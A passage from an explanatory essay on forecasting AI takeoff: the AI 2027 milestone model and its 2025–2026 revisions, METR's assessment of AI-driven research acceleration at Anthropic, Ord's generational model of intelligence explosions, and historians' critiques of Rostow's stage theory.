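| SIAR to superintelligence | 12 | 100 | 0.12 |
| Total | 24 | | 1.24 |

With AI's help, research that would take humans 24 years would take about 15 months. The first gap between milestones contains a sixth of the research but takes nearly two thirds of the time, because AI helps least at the start. Halving the first multiplier would therefore add 0.8 years, while halving the last would add 0.12 years.

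The baseline keeps the multiplier fixed until the next milestone and then makes it leap. In practice, AI would improve all the way along and research would speed up with it. If the multiplier climbs from m₁ to m₂ by a constant percentage for each human-only year of progress, a gap of *G* human-only years takes

t = G · (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

This correction shortens the first gap from 0.8 years to 0.4. If the second gap is corrected in the same way and the last multiplier stays at 100, the whole takeoff lasts about eight months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also let the multiplier rise in their simulation. Their median for the first gap is 0.3 years, which is slightly lower because they include the chance that there is no gap.

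Their later gaps are far longer than those in the baseline, at 19 human-only years from SAR to SIAR and 95 from SIAR to superintelligence. The multipliers are also larger, at 250 for SIAR and 2,000 for superintelligence, so more than a century of human-only research takes about a year. If SC arrived in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence would be April 2028, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

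The interval for the last human-only gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so the central estimate of 95 years is almost uninformative. The gap estimates are also not all independent. The AI Futures Project later explained that the forecasters had used their guess about the first gap to work out how quickly research gets harder, and had then used the result to estimate some of the other gaps, so an error in the first guess would affect those too. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast depends substantially on intuitive judgement.

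### Dating the first milestone

The takeoff method measures time from SC, so forecasters need another method to date SC itself. Lifland and Jurkovic extended a trend found by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success.

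Lifland thought that SC would require a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, which was about 16 doublings away, counting 2,000 working hours a year. At his estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, that would take six years and put SC in 2031. But he considered it equally likely that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, in which case the 16 doublings would take only three years. Jurkovic thought that a horizon of about six weeks would be enough, which was only ten doublings away. Even with perfect measurements of current AI, the date would depend on what horizon SC requires and whether the doublings speed up.

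AI would also speed up the research leading to SC. With this speedup included, the *AI 2027* model with Lifland's median settings gives September 2028 for steady doublings and January 2027 for accelerating ones. The December 2025 model gives December 2031. These differences are the source of the group's announcement that its timelines had lengthened by about three to five years.

The new forecast is five years later than January 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, about two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before SC. The old model left out the growing difficulty of software research, so if AI doubled researchers' output, software would improve twice as fast forever. Its code also contained a mistake. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, the multiplier halfway to SC should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06.

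Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added another. The fifth year came from new estimates of various inputs, including 0.6 years because the time horizon had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected. By the group's own accounting, the time horizon's slower growth explained only about an eighth of the total change.

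The forecasters' own expectations moved less than the model's output, because they had never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder (SC) was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028, both later than the scenario's date of March 2027. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the end of 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder (AC) was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Because an AC is easier to build than an SC, the change in medians slightly understates how far their expectations moved.

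The December model also changed the takeoff forecast by simulating computing power, staff, coding and research taste together instead of using a separate guess for each gap. The AI Futures Project divides the result into three stages: the automation of coding, the automation of research taste and the intelligence explosion. The same formulas apply in all three, and the milestones mark where new effects become important.

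With the median settings of *AI 2027*, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last if only research taste improves. The doublings get shorter in only 38 percent of simulations. Growth in computing power and coding ability can still drive a takeoff. Overall, Lifland estimated a 30 percent chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within a year and 60 percent within three.

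### The laboratories' own ladders

AI companies have also begun to publish milestones, based on the work they hand over to their systems. In October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced two goals: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it reported that it had achieved the first. Its "intern" carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI met its deadline, but it defined the goal and measured the result itself. A company can also put more money and staff into reaching a goal on time, so its dates differ from an outsider's forecast.

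OpenAI uses another scale to decide what safety measures a model needs. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model is at the High level if it helps each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, and at the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of the Critical level is producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, for several months. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected roughly that speed-up from automated coding alone, so the same pace of research could count as full automation on OpenAI's scale but only as the first milestone on theirs.

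Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's research and development into levels by how much of the work Claude does. Anthropic reported that 26 percent was at level AL4 in August 2026, meaning Claude led the work under human supervision. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so a different rater could change the index even if the work stayed the same.

### The revisions of 2026

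In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they had forecast in the AI 2027 scenario were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario's events took about a year and a half. If that continued, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later added that data up to July suggested a figure closer to 75 percent.

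The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65 percent average mostly reflected benchmark scores, data centre construction and similar measures. AI's speed-up of research, which matters most for takeoff, was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted, but the leading companies' revenue was at 80 percent and later exceeded the prediction.

By April 2026 the forecasters had moved their dates earlier again. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had kept up the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the shorter horizon alone makes his forecast about six months earlier, which is roughly a third of the move in his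 median from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives a similar change for Lifland, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In August the group tried to depend less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the part above 1. Kokotajlo uses a current uplift of 2 and assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months. Uplift would then reach 3 after five months, 5 after ten and 9 after fifteen. The new method shortened their forecasts only slightly.

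The next revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came less than three months later and was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They all now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

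| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; for Kokotajlo, also a lower requirement |
| Before November 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 | |
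| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

If METR is right, the forecasters' model failed badly. In August, even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and a pace near the bottom of that range would have been much less unlikely under the model.

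Lifland and colleagues estimate the date of the SAR in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Researchers' reports of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028, and the automation levels published by Anthropic point to late 2027. A calculation that combines AI's effect on research with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure built from many benchmarks, gives July or December 2027. Several of the methods use data from the same company or depend on METR's estimate, so the fairly close agreement between their results is weaker support than it seems.

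Lifland and colleagues also reran the forecast using only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those histories is February 2027, or later if they must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Neither date deserves much weight, because the remaining histories were unlikely under the model, which had just made a large error. They looked for the cause of that error but reached no firm conclusion.

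### Slower forecasts

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes the new evidence seriously but still thinks the group's forecast is too aggressive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agrees that a SAR could arrive in 2027 but puts the chance below 50 percent. If nobody slowed development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trend itself. He uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and argues that real research tasks are much messier than METR's. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. This is a serious objection to any date based on time horizons. It bears less directly on the November update, which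 relies mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released less of it.

In early 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* had supported a later date, using a model that does not separate coding from research taste and deliberately makes conservative assumptions. Its date is close to the December 2031 that Lifland's settings gave for SC. According to the METR note, takeoff could still be faster than the model predicts if superhuman research taste made AI development vastly more efficient.

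The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. The median member of its expert panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. TED-AI is therefore a better comparison than the SAR, but the institute's dates are still about twenty years later than the TED-AI forecast.

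The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and the institute itself thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

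This record is a good reason to discount the slower forecasts for the next year or two, but it is weaker evidence about 2047. Someone could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right about 2047 if it takes decades to get from good scores to AI that can do whole jobs. Naam's data give that possibility some support.

### Order, dates and the reasons for the changes

So far, the order of the milestones has held up better than their dates. Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of coding and of research fit the expectation that coding comes first. This test is easy to pass, though, because the definitions guarantee part of the order and none of the later milestones (the SAR, TED-AI and superintelligence) has been reached yet.

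The gap between automating coding and automating research is also uncertain. In the simulated histories that fit METR's estimate, AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which would put an automated coder close to a SAR. But this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Claude remains far behind skilled people at choosing goals. If Anthropic is right, these histories may match the current pace of progress for the wrong reason, and their dates for a SAR would be too early.

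Kokotajlo's dates have been unstable. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces his medians back to 2018, when he expected roughly human-level AI around 2070. His median moved to about 2050 by early 2020 and to 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved away from 2027 and came back. The milestones were not always the same, but anyone who had planned around his latest date would have had to change the plan several times.

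New evidence has played a growing part in these changes. Timelines lengthened in December 2025 mainly because of fixes to the model, and shortened in April mostly because time horizons grew faster. The November revision relied mainly on one outside estimate of what was happening inside one company.

The group did not attribute any of the changes to a decision to slow down or stop, and its forecasts assume that nobody will make one. Ordinary business decisions affect the dates, but the model treats them as trends. For example, slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year to the December forecast, and a company's directors could speed up or slow down that growth by changing its budget.

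## Does AI progress move in steps or along a smooth curve?

Milestone models define stages by thresholds on continuous quantities, such as time horizons and coding uplift. Forecasters can set a threshold anywhere, but it marks a real boundary between stages only if progress itself changes there. That change should show up as a step in the record, but people use "step" for at least three patterns, and only some of them would mark a boundary.

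### Releases, jumps and bends

Release schedules create many of the apparent steps in AI progress. Companies bring out a new model every few months, so a chart of the best available model rises on release days and stays flat in between. If the releases lie on a straight line, the steps show only how often companies release models. A jump is a release well above the line, after which progress returns to its old pace. A bend is a lasting change in the pace, and it can begin without any remarkable release.

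Suppose three companies each release a model every six months, and their scores start from 100.

| Release | Steady trend | Jump at the third release | Bend after the second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 125 | 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 130 | 130 |
| 5 | 125 | 135 | 140 |

After four releases, the company with the jump and the company with the bend have the same score, but the one with the bend is now improving twice as fast. Real scores are noisy, so it can take several more releases to tell the two apart.

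AI progress can also jump to a higher level and speed up at the same time. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared four measures of AI progress with a straight trend from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This looks like a boundary between stages, although several smoothly accelerating curves also fit well on any single measure.

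### What happens when AI improves in generations

The equations for an intelligence explosion in the earlier sections assume that AI improves continuously. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord asks what changes if it improves one generation at a time. AI might design better chips, make training more efficient or adjust its own weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but it has to finish each improvement before the better system can start on the next. He compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps too short to notice, whereas the steps in AI research can last months or years.

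A differential equation gives the rate of change at each instant:

dA/dt = f(A)

A difference equation gives the size of the next step:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Here *A* is the AI's ability and *n* counts the trips round the loop. Take f(A) = A², start with an ability of 1, and let one unit of time be six months. The differential equation has the solution A = 1/(1 − t), so ability becomes infinite after six months. Under the difference equation, the company has finished only one new model by then, with an ability of 2.

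| Generation | Ability | Finished, if every generation takes 6 months | Finished, if each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Start | Start |
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 42 | 18 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 24 months | 11.25 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 30 months | 11.6 months |

Ability in the table grows very fast, but with six-month generations it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this holds for any formula *f*, however fast it grows. A singularity, meaning infinite ability at a finite date, requires infinitely many generations before that date. If each generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 12 months. The size of the gains then hardly matters, since adding 1 to ability each time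 would be enough to produce a singularity.

He states the result as a theorem. If Tₙ is the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ is the gain in ability, there is a singularity exactly when the Tₙ have a finite sum and the ΔAₙ add up to infinity. A small difference in how fast generations shorten can decide the outcome. Generation times of 1/n shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit, and even multiplying ability by 2^A in every generation would not make up for that. Generation times of 1/n^1.01 shrink fast enough, and then gains as small as 1/n are sufficient.

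The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, speed would become infinite after four years. But it takes time to manufacture a new chip, however quickly someone designs it. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If no generation in the last column of the table could take less than a month, the company would have finished only four generations after a year, with an ability of 1,806 instead of infinity.

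So growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. In continuous models this happens only for a narrow family of equations, such as dA/dt = A·log(A), but it is the normal case when AI improves in generations. Shrinking doubling times, like those in Chan and colleagues' rule, therefore do not establish a singularity. In the table, the fourth six-month generation contains more than five doublings of ability and the fifth nearly eleven, so the doubling time approaches zero even though each generation still takes six months.

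For a stage model, the widening gaps between generations matter more than the singularity. The model with an ability of 42 is followed by one with 1,806, and nobody builds anything in between. The rule has no threshold, but the public would see a series of ever larger jumps. Ord warns that bigger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. They would also widen the leading company's advantage. A rival that stays one generation behind starts with half the leader's ability, and three generations later it has about a fortieth.

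### The case for thresholds

Some abilities are useful only when several parts work together. Suppose a research project has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes about 12 percent of its projects. At 95 percent it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. Each step has become only a little more reliable, but someone who counts finished projects sees AI go from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time.

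Removing the last human bottleneck could have an even larger effect. If AI does a share *s* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90 percent multiplies it by 10, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. Once the last 1 percent is automated, people no longer limit the pace, which then depends on how fast the AI works and how long its experiments take.

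But the same formula is also an argument against putting a stage boundary at full automation, because most of the change could happen before then. A company that automates its research gradually would already be working 100 times as fast before the last human task was automated. METR made a related criticism in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

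### The case from precursors

Paul Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a worse version is usually easier to make and many people are trying. The worse version may be slower, less reliable or more expensive, but it will already have begun to change the world by the time the better one arrives. He considered nuclear weapons the best counterexample but pointed out that they had unusual causes, since nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Anyone who believes AI has a threshold would have to find something comparable in AI.

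The project with 20 steps doesn't quite qualify. If people can easily spot the failures, an AI that finishes 36 percent of its projects is a useful precursor, and its makers would have plenty of warning. Later progress would come as a surprise only in work where one undetected mistake is very damaging, because nobody would use the AI for that work until it was nearly perfect.

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for jumps. It found ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's progress at the earlier rate, and 53 smaller or less certain cases. The ten include the first nuclear weapons and a new class of superconductors. Large jumps are possible, but because AI Impacts went looking for them, we can't use its count to estimate how often an ordinary technology produces one.

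Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assumes that AI progress is continuous in the sense that ability will not leap ahead when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be fast under this assumption. If AI begins to supply the research effort, that input could grow enormously within months, and ability could rise just as abruptly while remaining a smooth function of effort. The assumption is useful for planning because it implies that developers can test their safety methods on slightly weaker systems first. Because the paper adopts it as a working assumption, it is not independent evidence that AI will behave this way.

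### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders debating acceleration had little data from inside an AI company. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 staff and examined data on computing power, staffing, AI use and test scores. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

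Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speedup is about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. This estimate uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline and covers only well-specified tasks.

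Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the benchmark figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. To explain the lower number, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

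METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used when they revised their forecast.

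Some of the published evidence for this is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had given them little thought and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa had used a more objective number, the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Not all of his colleagues agreed, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

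The timing of the acceleration is better evidence. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that it seems to begin in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but she says none of these explains why it has lasted. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with a few signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

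Outsiders cannot check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but it admits that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR's careful outside judgement is stronger evidence than a company's own claim, but much weaker than the data would be.

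### Did Anthropic's progress jump or bend?

Before METR went in, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised the possibility that Claude Mythos was a single unusual result. Anthropic might have trained it with an exceptionally large increase in computing power that it could not keep repeating. Ord later made a similar objection to METR's figures. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that a much bigger training run usually brings a one-off gain, and that after allowing for it, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

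The two readings lead to different forecasts. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and has gained 19 in the last year. If the trend has bent upward, we should expect about 19 more next year. If 5 of those points were a one-off gain from the size of Mythos, we should expect about 14. Both forecasts are above the old rate, but on Ord's reading more than half of the 9-point increase would disappear next year.

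METR included scores from three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9. If progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos, later models should have lowered the estimate. This favours a bend over a step, although three models from one company are a short series.

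Rodriguez also reports a different reply to Ord from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Shlegeris argues that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, and that the redacted evidence made METR take the higher figure more seriously. That may well be true, but it can persuade only people who already trust METR's judgement.

It is also unclear how the scores relate to useful work. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier ones. It may also miss sudden gains in what AI achieves. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A steady rise in ability can produce a sudden run of solved problems once it reaches the level they require.

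Even if AI progress did speed up, it did not necessarily enter a new stage, and the evidence for a new stage is much weaker than the evidence for a speedup. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The speedup therefore does not mark the date when AI became the main cause of progress, and nobody has identified when that happened. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speedup is a return to normal.

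### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had set its own boundary before METR arrived, at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal before reaching that point, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that statement with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below the threshold of 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration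 of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the investigation and of Anthropic's policy.

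Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in its latest filing for a stock market listing, that it has crossed the line, given the current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it is still evaluating the implications.

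If her account is right, the dispute is nearly over, but it concerned a threshold that marks no visible change in the research. Nothing happens to a laboratory when its acceleration goes from 1.97 to 2.03, and no available method could detect the difference. The threshold matters because Anthropic attached promises to it. Its managers could have chosen 1.5 or 3 and would then have had to take the same precautions at a different time. The threshold is useful for holding the company to its word, but people made it and can change it, so it doesn't support the claim that AI development has natural stages.

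### Will the acceleration sustain itself?

A company that has doubled its pace might keep the new pace for years or double it again. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Ramez Naam, who also disputes METR's time horizons, estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simplified loop shows what is at stake. Suppose each unit of progress improves AI enough to produce a further *g* units, which in turn produce g² more, and so on. The total is

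1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

If *g* is below 1, the loop multiplies progress by a fixed factor and then stops adding to it. If *g* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and the loop sustains itself. If we apply this model to Naam's estimate, *g* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by 11 to 25 percent.

METR's central estimate implies a stronger loop. A speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a *g* of about 0.4, which would have to grow to about two and a half times that size to reach 1. But METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3. If it is, and AI still accounts for 80 percent of it, *g* is a little under 0.2, which is within the range of Naam's estimate. So Naam and METR may differ more in emphasis than in their numbers.

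Both figures assume that *g* stays constant, but it could rise as AI takes over more of the work or fall as ideas get harder to find, so neither is a forecast. The sum also ignores how long each round takes, which is the focus of Ord's paper. People would have far more time to react to a self-sustaining loop with a generation time of a year than to one with a generation time of a week.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt a sudden takeoff for a different reason. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, predates METR's report by more than a year and a half. It separates the invention of AI methods from the development and adoption of products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. METR's findings concern how fast one company improves its models, not how fast others put them to use, so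 they do not refute this.

The findings show that the argument is weakest inside AI companies. A company can use its own new model long before the public sees it and has no outside customers to persuade, so adoption is probably faster there than anywhere else. If the loop did become self-sustaining, ability could rise very quickly inside a few companies while most workplaces changed at an ordinary pace. That would be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's measure, but takeoff might not yet have started by Christiano's economic measure.

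## What do historians object to in stage models?

Economists and historians argued about stage models long before anyone applied them to AI. One of the longest arguments began in 1956, when Rostow published an article on the "take-off" into steady economic growth, an idea he developed into a full theory in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (Rostow, 1960). Some critics doubted that his stages had real boundaries, or that every country had to go through them in the same order. Others objected to the whole approach because it seemed to leave out the people who made the decisions.

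### Rostow's take-off

Rostow sorted all societies into five stages. A traditional society lacks modern science, which limits how much each person can produce. In the preconditions stage, the country develops banks, transport, wider education and an effective national government, often after a more advanced power has intruded. During take-off, growth becomes normal. In the drive to maturity, modern technology spreads from a few industries to the rest of the economy. In the age of high mass consumption, ordinary people buy cars and household appliances, and governments spend more on welfare.

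Take-off had three conditions. Investment had to rise from about 5 percent of national income to more than 10 percent. At least one large manufacturing industry had to grow fast enough to make other industries grow too. The country also needed institutions that could sustain growth once it began.

The investment figures come from simple arithmetic. If it takes £3.50 of investment to raise yearly output by £1, a country that invests 5 percent of its income grows by about 1.4 percent a year, which may barely keep up with its population. If it invests 10 percent, it grows by about 2.9 percent a year, and people get richer.

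Rostow expected boundaries between stages because new industries tend to grow fastest when they are young, so an economy that depends on cotton, then railways, then cars will grow in distinct phases. He dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783 and thought a country usually reached maturity about sixty years after its take-off began, though he warned against being dogmatic about that number.

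The economist Simon Kuznets thought the boundaries between Rostow's stages were too vague. In *Notes on the Take-Off* (Kuznets, 1963), he complained that Rostow had not said what distinguishes modern growth from earlier kinds. Kuznets wanted each stage to have a combination of features found in no other stage. A doubling of investment within two or three decades might have qualified as such a feature, but his own long-run estimates mostly did not show one.

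| Country | Rostow's take-off | Investment as a share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 4 percent in 1700–1740 and 6.5 percent in 1770–1800 (England and Wales only); 10 percent in the 1860s |
| Germany | 1850–1873 | Already 8.4 percent in 1851–1860; 11.6 percent in 1871–1880 |
| Sweden | 1868–1890 | About 5.5 percent in the 1860s; 10 percent in the 1930s |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | Rose much as Rostow described |
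| Argentina | From 1935 | Well above 10 percent for most of 1900–1930; below 10 percent in the 1930s |

In Britain, the country that Rostow's theory should fit best, the change took about a century. In Argentina, investment was low just when take-off should have raised it. Kuznets did not consider the evidence conclusive, because many of the records start too late. The American figures, for instance, begin in 1869, nine years after Rostow's American take-off ended.

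Kuznets later moved some way towards Rostow. In *Reflections on the Debate as of 1990*, Rostow reports that by 1971 Kuznets accepted a break between earlier and modern growth, and that Kuznets's starting dates for eight countries were close to his own. Rostow was not a neutral judge, but even if he was right about the dates, they show only that modern growth had a beginning in each country, not that investment doubled at that point. The boundary may therefore be real even though Rostow's test for it was poor.

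### How latecomers changed the order

Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, challenged the fixed order of stages. *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness* (St John, 2021) describes his model as an attempt to explain the main features of industrial development in backward economies. Gerschenkron found that latecomers often lacked a supposed precondition and used something else in its place. If every country needed the same preconditions, the latecomers should have repeated Britain's path.

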